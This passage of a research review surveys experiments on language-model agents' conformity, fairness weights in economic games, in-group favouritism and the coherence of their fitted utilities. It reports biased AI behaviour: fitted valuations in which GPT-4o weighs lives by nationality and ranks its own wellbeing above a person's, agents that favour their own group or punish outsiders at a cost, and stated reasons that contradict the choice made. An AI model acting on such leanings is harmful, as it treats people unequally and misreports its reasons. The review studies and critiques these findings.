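Position cannot explain the models' weak-influence results, however, because each agent got the titles in a new random order. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people in that condition. But the prompt gave the models exact counts, and a later section covers evidence that herding shrinks when majorities are not stated outright.

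### Groups that can change their minds

An agent in the Music Lab chooses once, so its recommendation stays in the count permanently. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose members can reconsider. In the basic set-up, 50 copies of one model each hold one of two opinions. A program picks an agent at random, shows it a shuffled list of the opinions that the other 49 support, and asks which one it wants to support. The program repeats these steps many times. The agents remember nothing between turns, including their own previous answers.

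If $N_a$ agents hold the first opinion and $N_b$ the second, the balance of the group is $m = (N_a - N_b)/N$. It runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion nearly always fitted one formula:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\right\}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if 90% of the group already holds the second opinion, then $m = -0.8$ and an agent chooses the first only 8% of the time. The majority therefore stays with the second opinion, even though every agent is biased towards the first. With $\beta = 2$, this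 can happen whenever the bias is smaller than about 0.27. It cannot happen when $\beta$ is 1 or less.

De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of Gemma 3 27B could become trapped in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. For example, groups of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but when 90% of the agents started with the second opinion, almost every group stayed with it. By contrast, groups of the same model choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up supporting renewable energy. Adding agents that never changed their opinion could also push a group into adopting the opinion it would not otherwise choose, and some groups kept that opinion after those agents had left.

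De Marzo and colleagues call such a group misaligned because it has settled on the opposite of what it chooses from an even start. The term does not imply harm, since the 100 pairs include cats and dogs. Their result also differs from a cascade in the Music Lab because they imposed most of the lopsided starting positions themselves. The experiment therefore shows whether a group can escape from a majority, not how often one forms by accident.

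De Marzo and colleagues also report that more advanced models follow majorities more closely, which seems to contradict the link with capability in the Music Lab. The two experiments may measure different abilities. De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or down to a minimum in the models that had it, and gave agents almost no information except a shuffled list of 49 opinions. A better model may simply be better at telling which opinion is in the majority. In the Music Lab, agents saw the count as a number and could judge the lyrics for themselves.

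### Groups that gain by agreeing

Following others makes sense when the aim is to do the same thing. People need to use the same word for an object or drive on the same side of the road, and any choice works as long as everyone makes it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether LLM agents can arrive at such conventions. The program drew random pairs from a group of 24 agents, and both agents in a pair named one of ten letters at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see only its own last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a group.

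Whole groups nevertheless agreed on one letter with all four models, and did so by round 15 with three of them. Llama 2, the oldest model, was the slowest. All four models date from before 2025, so these speeds may not hold for newer ones. Agents in this game don't see how many others chose each letter. No letter is better than another, so agents don't give up any useful private judgement by following a partner.

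Flint Ashery and colleagues measured which letter each group settled on, as well as how quickly it agreed. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory named M 51% of the time, which is statistically no different from a coin toss. Yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias appeared only once agents had a history. After two failed encounters, an agent that had just seen its partner name M chose M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which could be chance.

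Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and introduced a committed minority, agents that always named the other letter. Five of 24 were enough to convert groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from either letter. For Llama 3, one agent in a group of 48 could overturn agreement on Q, but overturning agreement on M took six. Groups of Llama 2 needed 11 of 24 for one letter and 16, a majority, for the other. An earlier experiment with people had put the threshold at about 25%.

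Critics objected that the models may recognise the game from their training and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that an agent cannot work out which letter will win just from knowing the game.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the game to groups of two to about 10,000 agents. Asking a model for every move would have cost too much, so they recorded how likely the model was to name each of two words given each of the 1,365 possible memories, and ran the simulations from these probabilities. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, using words with social meanings.

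Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed one that single agents lacked. For instance, a single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Flint and colleagues call this gap between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", and they distinguish it from a conflict with human values.

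The outcome was also more certain in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents had to agree on "White" or "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. The number of agents needed to make the outcome certain ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The outcome of a cascade need not become more predictable as the group grows, because agents act one after another and the first few choices start the count that everyone after them sees. In the naming game, all agents start with empty memories and meet in random pairs, so the effects of chance encounters average out as the group grows. The model's own bias then decides the result, and two large groups of the same model will usually agree on the same word. Two Music Lab worlds of the same model, however, can end up with different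 hits.

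## How much weight do agents give to other players' payoffs?

In a dictator game, unlike in the urn game and the Music Lab, an agent's choice changes what someone else earns. Its choices therefore show how much of its own payoff it will give up to raise or lower another's. In 2002, the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published a way to summarise such choices with two numbers, and Leng and Yuan applied it to GPT-4.

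### Two weights and a choice rule

Call the other player A and the agent B, and their payoffs $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$. The agent's utility is a weighted average of the two:

$$u_B = \begin{cases}\rho\,\pi_A + (1-\rho)\,\pi_B & \text{if } \pi_B > \pi_A\\[2pt] \sigma\,\pi_A + (1-\sigma)\,\pi_B & \text{if } \pi_B < \pi_A\end{cases}$$

The weight on the other player's payoff is $\rho$ when the agent is ahead and $\sigma$ when it is behind. If the payoffs are equal, the weights make no difference. Different values correspond to familiar motives:

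- If both weights are zero, the agent is selfish.
- If $\rho$ is positive and $\sigma$ is negative, the agent dislikes unequal payoffs. It wants a poorer player to have more and a richer one to have less. Leng and Yuan call the first tendency charity and the second envy.
- If both are positive, the agent values gains for either player. When both equal one half, it cares only about the total.
- If both are negative, the agent is competitive and will pay to get further ahead.

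Real choices are never perfectly consistent, so Charness and Rabin add a logit rule, which turns utilities into probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{B1}) = \frac{e^{\gamma u(\text{B1})}}{e^{\gamma u(\text{B1})}+e^{\gamma u(\text{B2})}}$$

The parameter $\gamma$ measures how sensitive choices are to differences in utility. When $\gamma$ is zero, the agent chooses between two options at random. When it is 0.015, the value Charness and Rabin found for people, the agent picks the option worth 100 more points about 82% of the time. The estimates are the values of $\rho$, $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ that make the observed choices most probable.

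### The estimates for GPT-4

| | $\rho$ (when ahead) | $\sigma$ (when behind) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.370 | −0.077 |
| People, Charness and Rabin (2002) | 0.423 | −0.014 |
| People, Yan Chen and Sherry Li (2009) | 0.427 | −0.049 |

Taken literally, these numbers measure how many points a player would give up to change the other player's payoff. When ahead, GPT-4 would give up one point if the other player gained more than 1.7, and people would do so for a gain of about 1.4. When behind, GPT-4 would give up one point to reduce the richer player's payoff by 14. People would do so only for a reduction of 72 points in the 2002 experiment and about 21 in the 2009 experiment. GPT-4 therefore looks slightly less charitable and somewhat more envious than people, though the two groups of people also differ a good deal in envy.

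The paper contradicts itself in places. Its text gives $\sigma$ as −0.052, but the equation and the table give −0.077. The text also says that both of GPT-4's weights are larger than the human ones, but GPT-4's 0.370 is smaller than the human 0.423. The paper reports $\gamma$ as −0.0180, which would mean that GPT-4 tended to pick the option it valued less. This must be a sign error, because with a negative $\gamma$ the fitted weights would predict GPT-4's choices worse than a coin toss. With +0.018, the fit is close to the one Leng and Yuan report.

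### Do the weights describe the choices?

GPT-4 played five dictator games. The table lists payoffs as (other player, agent). It compares the share of runs in which GPT-4 chose the more generous option with the share that the fitted weights predict at $\gamma = 0.018$.

| Less generous option | More generous option | Predicted to choose the generous option | Did choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (750, 400) | 38% | 87% |
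| (400, 400) | (750, 375) | 28% | 7% |
| (300, 600) | (700, 500) | 48% | 20% |
| (200, 700) | (600, 600) | 82% | 80% |
| (0, 800) | (400, 400) | 13% | 87% |

The model correctly predicts the agent's usual choice in the fourth game. Keeping 700 and leaving the other player 200 is worth $0.37 \times 200 + 0.63 \times 700 = 515$, while 600 each is worth 600. The agent should therefore usually share, and it did so 80% of the time.

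In the fifth game, keeping all 800 points is worth $0.63 \times 800 = 504$ to the agent, and splitting them equally is worth 400. By this calculation, the agent should usually keep everything, but it shared in 87% of runs.

No pair of weights produces GPT-4's usual choice in all five games, so better estimates would not solve this problem. An agent that prefers (400, 400) to (0, 800) must have a $\rho$ above one half. An agent that prefers (750, 400) to (400, 400) must have a positive $\sigma$, since it gets 400 either way and ends up behind. With those weights, (300, 600) is worth less than 450 and (700, 500) is worth more than 500, so the agent should choose (700, 500). But GPT-4 chose (300, 600) in 80% of runs.

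A cruder rule fits all five games: help the other player if doing so doesn't reduce your own payoff, otherwise split equally if that option is available, and otherwise take the larger payoff. Many other rules would fit too, so five games can't establish that GPT-4 followed this one. But GPT-4 may have had a special preference for exactly equal shares, which the utility function can't represent.

The overall fit is also poor. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per game. If so, the fitted model gave a typical probability of 57% to 60% to the choices GPT-4 made, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The weights are best treated as a rough average over 22 or more games, most of which were not dictator games.

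### How GPT-4 treated kind and unkind partners

In these other games, which Charness and Rabin call response games, A moves first and can either take a fixed outcome or let B decide. For example, A might turn down an outcome that gives A 750 points and B nothing. B then chooses whether A gets 400 or 750, and B gets 400 either way. A's move is kind because it raises B's payoff from nothing to 400. If A instead turns down 550 points each, the same move is unkind because it lowers B's payoff from 550 to 400. An agent that cares only about final payoffs should choose the same way in both cases, so any difference in B's choices is evidence of direct reciprocity.

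Leng and Yuan report that GPT-4 rewarded kind moves about 10% of the time and punished unkind ones about 27% of the time. They conclude that it reciprocates harm more readily than help. Their table does not support this very well. Three pairs of options appear in all three kinds of game, which allows a direct comparison:

| Less generous option | More generous option | Generous as dictator | Generous after a kind move | Generous after an unkind move |
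|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (750, 400) | 87% | 47% | 33% |
| (400, 400) | (750, 375) | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| (0, 800) | (400, 400) | 87% | 20% | 7% |
| Average | | 60% | 22% | 13% |

GPT-4 made ten generous choices out of 45 with kind partners and six out of 45 with unkind ones, a difference that could easily be chance. It was much less generous than in the dictator games whenever the prompt mentioned an earlier move by the partner, even a helpful one. The same happened with (200, 700) and (600, 600), where it shared in 80% of runs as dictator but never after a kind move. Leng and Yuan suspect that GPT-4 could not reason well enough about other players' intentions.

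In the first game of the table, 94% of Charness and Rabin's human subjects gave a kind partner the extra 350 points, which didn't reduce their own payoffs. For GPT-4, Leng and Yuan report about 20% in their text, but their table implies 47%. The table is probably right, since only 47% reproduces their overall reward rate of 10%.

The 27% for punishment combines two different situations. In five of the games with an unkind partner, GPT-4 would have lost between 50 and 200 points by hurting the partner, and it never did so. In the other five, the option that was worse for the partner gave GPT-4 the same payoff or a higher one, so choosing it meant only withholding a favour. GPT-4 chose it 65% of the time.

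### Eight models in the 2024 revision

In their October 2024 revision, Leng and Yuan replaced the two weights with a regression. For each choice, they recorded which option gave the agent a higher payoff, which put it further ahead of the other player, which had the smaller gap between the two payoffs, and which had the larger combined payoff. The regression estimates how strongly each of these four comparisons predicts the agent's decision. A perfectly selfish agent would have a coefficient of about 1 on the first comparison and about 0 on the other three.

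Most of the eight models scored below 1 on self-interest and gave some weight to the total payoff. Most gave little weight to competition. Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were fairly strongly averse to unequal payoffs, with coefficients of about 0.4 to 0.5. The larger or newer GPT and Mistral models were less self-interested than the smaller or older ones, but the more capable Llama models were more self-interested than the less capable ones. Leng and Yuan suggest that developers' later training made GPT and Mistral models more considerate and Llama models more goal-driven.

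These trends rest on only two to four models per developer, all from before 2025. The regression records which option is better on each criterion but not by how much, so giving up 200 points to help someone counts the same as giving up 600. It therefore can't measure how much an agent would give up to help another player, which $\rho$ and $\sigma$ were meant to do.

An example response in the revision also shows why the stated reasons need checking. The model could give the other player 200 points and itself 400, or give the other player 600 and itself 200. Its stated reason for choosing the second option was that it "leans more towards equity", but that option doubles the gap between the players from 200 points to 400.

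The revision gives better evidence of direct reciprocity. Leng and Yuan told each model that its partner had either helped or harmed it, and compared how often it then chose the option that was better for the partner. Every model except Mistral 7B helped more often after being helped. The two GPT models reacted most strongly, while the Llama models and Mixtral showed differences of up to about 20 percentage points. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4 had reacted only weakly. Leng and Yuan have since used simpler games and a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, and either change could explain the difference.

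### Generosity in newer models

The most common test of newer models is the textbook dictator game. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave it to eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times. Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Grok, Gemini and Llama 3 often gave away more than half. Only Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, leaned more often towards keeping the money.

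In this game, an agent gives up one point for each point the other player receives. It should therefore keep everything if its $\rho$ is below one half, and give at least until the shares are equal if its $\rho$ is above one half. It should go beyond an equal split only if its $\sigma$ is also above one half, which means that it values a richer player's points more than its own. Such a weight is implausible as a stable preference. Einwiller and colleagues mention other possible explanations, including that a model has no interests of its own or that it treats fairness as the safe answer.

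*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave more than people do in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it, most of the models accepted lower offers than people do. The GPT model accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs.

Researchers often describe ultimatum games with a utility function by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which has an envy parameter $\alpha$ for being behind and a guilt parameter $\beta$ for being ahead:

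$$u_i = x_i - \alpha\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

This expands to Charness and Rabin's function, with $\rho = \beta$ and $\sigma = -\alpha$. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found more guilt and less envy in language models than in people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in Google's Gemma, with a guilt parameter of $\beta = 0.542$ and an envy parameter of $\alpha = 0.454$, whereas people usually have more envy than guilt.

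Gemma's envy estimate is doubtful, however. An $\alpha$ of 0.454 implies that Gemma would reject any offer below about 24% of the total, but the same study reports that it accepted any positive offer. The estimate is also six times as large as the one Leng and Yuan obtained for GPT-4, which they considered high. Part of this difference arises because rejecting a low offer in an ultimatum game also punishes the person who made it. Estimates from ultimatum games therefore mix envy with reciprocity and are not comparable with those from dictator games.

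Reasoning models may be less generous than chat models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with the chat model GPT-4o. The reasoning model gave less in the dictator game and cooperated less in two other games. It was also less willing to punish players who had broken a norm of cooperation, including when it was only a bystander.

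Later reasoning models reciprocate strongly. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 in a repeated game with either a generous partner or an extortionist, who cooperates only as much as it takes to keep the other player cooperating. The models' cooperation averaged 91.2 out of 100 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionists.

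An agent that cooperates with a generous partner may have a social preference or may merely be investing in future rounds. The last round helps to separate these explanations, because cooperating then gives up points with nothing to gain later. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT 5.2 always defected. GPT 5.2's earlier cooperation therefore looks mostly strategic, while Claude 4.6 acted as a player with a social preference would.

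Many newer models also pay to punish other players, unlike GPT-4 in the response games. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups of agents played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People typically start by contributing about half, then contribute less each round as they notice others holding back. Of the 11 models, seven ended up contributing more than at the start, three the same amount and only one less.

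When agents could pay to reduce another player's earnings, they did so in a median of 97% of runs. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on this punishment, which was meant to support cooperation. Two small Qwen models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

All of these results are hard to interpret because a small contribution may mean that an agent gives little weight to others' payoffs, fails to think ahead, or expects others to contribute little. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to separate these causes in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, which studies three mid-sized models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). Their utility function includes the agent's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. They extend the logit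 rule with the chance that an agent looks only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat its last action, and occasional random choices. The prompt tells the agent exactly what rule its scripted partner follows, so differences in expectations can explain much less of its behavior.

This fuller model predicted new choices better than one in which agents always plan perfectly. But the weights Abels and colleagues estimated from standard choice tasks, including dictator-style ones, did not consistently predict how the same language models played social dilemmas.

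### Favouring one's own group

The weight an agent gives to another player's payoff may also depend on who that player is. In human experiments, people often favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, as in Chen and Li's 2009 experiment, which grouped people by which of two painters they preferred. Leng and Yuan repeated their GPT-4 games with a line in the prompt that put the partner in the same group or the other group.

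| | Same group | No groups mentioned | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rewarded a kind move | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-4 punished an unkind move | 13% | 27% | 51% |
| GPT-4's $\rho$ | 0.601 | 0.370 | 0.327 |
| People's $\rho$ (2009 experiment) | 0.474 | 0.427 | 0.323 |

The effect was strong in some individual games. GPT-4 always gave up 100 of its 600 points to raise the payoff of a member of its own group from 300 to 700, but never did so for an outsider. When it could give an outsider 350 points without losing any itself, it always refused, compared with only 13% of the time when the prompt mentioned no groups. It also gave up between 50 and 150 points to reduce an unkind outsider's payoff from 800 points to zero in 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the game.

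In the revision, only the two strongest models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, showed large group effects. Sharing a group raised the coefficient on the total payoff by 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.40 for Llama 3 70B, and both became less self-interested.

### Labels, stakes and history

These experiments show that a label can change an agent's choices, but agents in real use would usually also have a history with one another. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) set out to separate the effect of labels from the effect of history. The study covers 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, with about 4,400 small societies and 3.3 million model calls.

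A typical society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one of the other, and a log records who gave what to whom. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions, some with the log or the group labels hidden. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the number it gives to the outsider, so it ranges from −10 to 10.

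Chen used two versions of the decision. In the first, the agent divides ten points between the two candidates and gets none itself. In the second, the agent can also keep points. Earlier work had used the first design, including *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), where 64 agents in two random groups never allocated anything to themselves.

The results depended heavily on whether giving was free or costly. For GPT-4.1 mini, the label alone produced 6.23 points of favouritism when giving was free and 1.84 when it was costly. Ten rounds of history added 0.42 points in the free version and 3.77 in the costly one. Across all 12 OpenAI models with a sizeable label effect in the free version, the median effect fell from about 6 points in that version to about 2 in the costly one. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of splits that gave everything to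 one side from more than half to a quarter.

Chen concludes that the label effect in earlier studies, including Leng and Yuan's, is largely an artefact of letting agents give without reducing their own payoff. But in most of Leng and Yuan's games the agent's own payoff was at stake, and GPT-4 gave up 100 points for its own group based only on a label. The two results may still be compatible, because Chen's models also showed a small label effect when giving reduced their own payoff, and a choice between only two options can turn a slight preference into the same answer every time.

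Some of the history effect comes from agents giving away more points overall. Without a log, most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, and with a log they kept at most 2.8. An agent that gives away four points and splits them 3 to 1 has a favouritism of 2. If it gives away eight and splits them 6 to 2, its favouritism rises to 4, although it is no more biased than before.

### What agents copy from their group

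Chen's scripted histories avoid this problem, because every agent has a log and only the log's content changes. In one script, each group favours itself. In another, everyone splits equally, and in a third, the agent's own group favours the other group. In a fourth, each group favours itself, but a particular member of the agent's group has been stingy to the agent and a particular outsider has been generous to it. The table gives results for six of the models.

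| Model | Label alone, free | Label alone, costly | Added by real history, costly | Script: groups favour themselves | Script: own group favours the other | Script: stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 4.76 | 6.42 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
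| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 5.74 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Agents from all 18 models favoured the other group when they had seen their own group do so. When everyone had split equally, favouritism was close to zero. Chen therefore describes favouritism as conformity to what the group has done, much like following the counts in the Music Lab. The stronger models also judged individuals by their own record rather than their group when the two conflicted, while the four smallest OpenAI models still favoured the stingy member of their own group.

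An agent that looks fair may not have a fixed preference for fairness. In societies with a real history, GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions. But all the agents in such a society are copies of Astra, so each saw the others splitting equally. When Astra instead saw a scripted history in which both groups favoured themselves, it favoured its own group by 5.61 points. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly copied favouritism towards its own group, though it did copy generosity towards the other group.

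Favouritism also survived when Chen hid the labels but left the names visible. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) ran six families of models through 500 turns of interaction, and Chen argues that such work can mistake recognition of individuals for a lasting group bias. To test this, Chen gave the two candidates new names that did not appear in the log. Favouritism then fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when the labels were hidden, but extended even to strangers when they were visible.

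The same study provides strong evidence of direct reciprocity. In one script, two members of the agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along with it. When the agent later divided 10 points between one of those two and an uninvolved outsider, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the offender about 0. Most models also gave less to uninvolved members of their group, and usually kept the points for themselves.

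An apology or the return of the lost points partly restored agents' favouritism towards their own group, but a public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group worked best. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism was 2.3 points if nobody did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. The stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing, whichever remedy the group tried.

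## Do these preferences stay the same from one prompt or task to the next?

The preferences in the previous section came from particular prompts and games. They can help predict what an agent will do elsewhere only if they hold when the prompt or the game changes. Researchers use words like "stable" and "consistent" for four different properties:

- Repeatability: the agent gives the same answer when it gets the same question again.
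- Coherence: its answers to different questions fit together, so that a single utility function could have produced them all.
- Robustness: it gives the same weight to other players' payoffs when the researcher changes the wording or the format.
- Transfer: it acts the same way in a different task that involves the same trade-off.

A model can have some of these properties without the others. At temperature 0, for example, it repeats nearly every answer, but it may still answer differently if the question changes slightly.

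### How to test for coherence

Economists speak of revealed preferences when they infer what people want from what they choose. The basic test looks for cycles. Suppose an agent in a series of dictator games makes three choices, with payoffs written as (other player, agent). It prefers (400, 400) to (0, 800), it prefers (0, 800) to (200, 700), and it prefers (200, 700) to (400, 400). A utility function $U$ that fits these choices would need

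$$U(400,400) > U(0,800) > U(200,700) > U(400,400),$$

which is impossible, because no number is larger than itself. Such an agent is also easy to exploit. Someone could charge it one point for each swap to an option it prefers, and after three swaps it would have its original option back and three points fewer.

An agent that tosses a coin for each choice produces a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. A cycle rate is therefore impressive only if it is well below 25%.

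An agent can pass the test without having social, or even sensible, preferences. An agent that always takes the larger payoff for itself never produces a cycle, nor does one that ranks options alphabetically. GPT-4's usual choices in its five dictator games also contain no cycle, so some utility function fits them, although no pair of weights $\rho$ and $\sigma$ does.

### Small changes to the prompt

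For their October 2024 revision, Leng and Yuan changed one part of the set-up at a time and re-estimated the preferences of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B.

| What changed | Values | Effect on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Stated value of 100 points | $0.01 to $10,000 | Little |
| Stated yearly income | $17,000 to $216,056 | Little, though GPT-4 and Mixtral were slightly more self-interested at the lowest income |
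| Temperature | 0.2 or 0.8 | Little, though Llama was slightly more averse to unequal payoffs at 0.8 |
| Demographic persona | Age, gender, record of giving | No significant effect |
| Strategy persona | Four strategies | Large, in the direction of the strategy |
| Step-by-step prompting | Present or absent | Different for each model |

The result for stakes does not necessarily show that the models' preferences are stable. The value of a point varied by a factor of a million, and a person who gives away 100 points worth one cent might well keep them if they were worth $10,000. The models may have had a preference that holds at any stakes, or they may have ignored the exchange rate. Leng and Yuan note that language models have no personal motives that payment could appeal to.

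The four strategies came from the students in Chen and Li's 2009 experiment. They were to earn as much as possible, to earn more than the other player, to choose equal payoffs, and to earn as much as possible for both players. All three models shifted towards whichever strategy the prompt described. The fairness persona, for instance, produced the strongest aversion to unequal payoffs. A strategy persona is close to an instruction, so this mainly shows that the models follow instructions. It also means a user can override a model's default preferences with one sentence.

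The result for demographic personas matters more to social scientists, who may hope to simulate a population by giving agents different ages and genders. Doing so produced almost no variety in these games. Personas seem to need explicit information about generosity to produce more. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents scores for nine psychological traits and asked how willing they were to donate, volunteer or help in other ways. "Altruistic tendency" best predicted GPT-4o's answers, but giving an agent that score comes close to stating the answer in the prompt.

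According to Leng and Yuan, asking models to reason step by step made Llama more self-interested and Mixtral more generous. They report in the main text that it also made GPT-4 more generous, but they report the opposite in the appendix. Step-by-step prompting also made GPT-4 reciprocate more and Mixtral reciprocate less. A comparison between two models can therefore depend on whether the prompt asks for reasoning.

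### Do models have coherent values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for cycles on a much larger scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from this list. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and calculated how often each model preferred one outcome to the other.

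They then gave each outcome $x$ a mean utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $v_x$, chosen so that the following formula came as close as possible to the observed choices:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the one with the higher mean 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts comparisons not used to fit it, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

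Larger models had stronger and more coherent preferences. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the fitted utilities measure how much a model values different people. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They inferred these exchange rates from curves fitted to many separate choices, rather than from anything the model stated directly.

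The following month, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged this result in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries, using two answer scales. A four-point scale, which forced the model to lean towards one country, produced an unequal ranking much like the one in the original study. A five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the format of the question.

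Khan and colleagues' other experiments, on five models, support this view. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked the models to reply with a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between human answers from 15 countries. They also had the models rate pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of six cultural dimensions. They ran these tests at temperature 0, so answers to the same prompt were highly repeatable, but they were not robust to changes in the prompt.

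*Utility Engineering* partly answers this criticism. When two outcomes are close, some models always choose "A" or always choose "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and they found that this made the utilities fit much better. With this averaging, a model that was indifferent between countries would show no ranking. Khan and colleagues also compared each pair in both directions, but a ranking still appeared on their four-point scale. GPT-4o therefore probably did lean towards some countries, but too weakly to favour them when it could choose "No preference".

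Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities stayed the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated highly across all these versions. But a correlation over hundreds of outcomes depends mostly on the large differences. The outcomes include both an asteroid devastating the Earth and a free kayak, and a typing error is unlikely to reverse a preference between those two. Khan and colleagues tested much closer choices, such as two versions of one cover letter. Models may well rank very different outcomes consistently and still give unreliable answers when the options are close.

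Someone who says they don't mind whether they get tea or coffee may still take tea most of the time. Whether an agent's stated indifference or its forced choices better predict its behaviour depends on whether its task includes a neutral option. The dictator games with two fixed outcomes have no neutral option, so a slight leaning can decide every choice. An agent that can divide a budget equally may never show that leaning.

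### What later models added

The models in both of these studies date from before 2025 or shortly after, but newer models' preferences are also coherent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) again found that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences, this time using choices between real-world tasks. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) had tried to compare what models say with what they do by asking them general questions and then asking about detailed cases, including 23 about reciprocity. *AI Revealed Preferences* argues that a model answering a question about a detailed hypothetical case is still only stating a preference.

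*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, on four topics. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, reached 93.6%, so this kind of coherence no longer requires a very large model. But the paper also found that the outcomes models consistently preferred did not reliably work as incentives.

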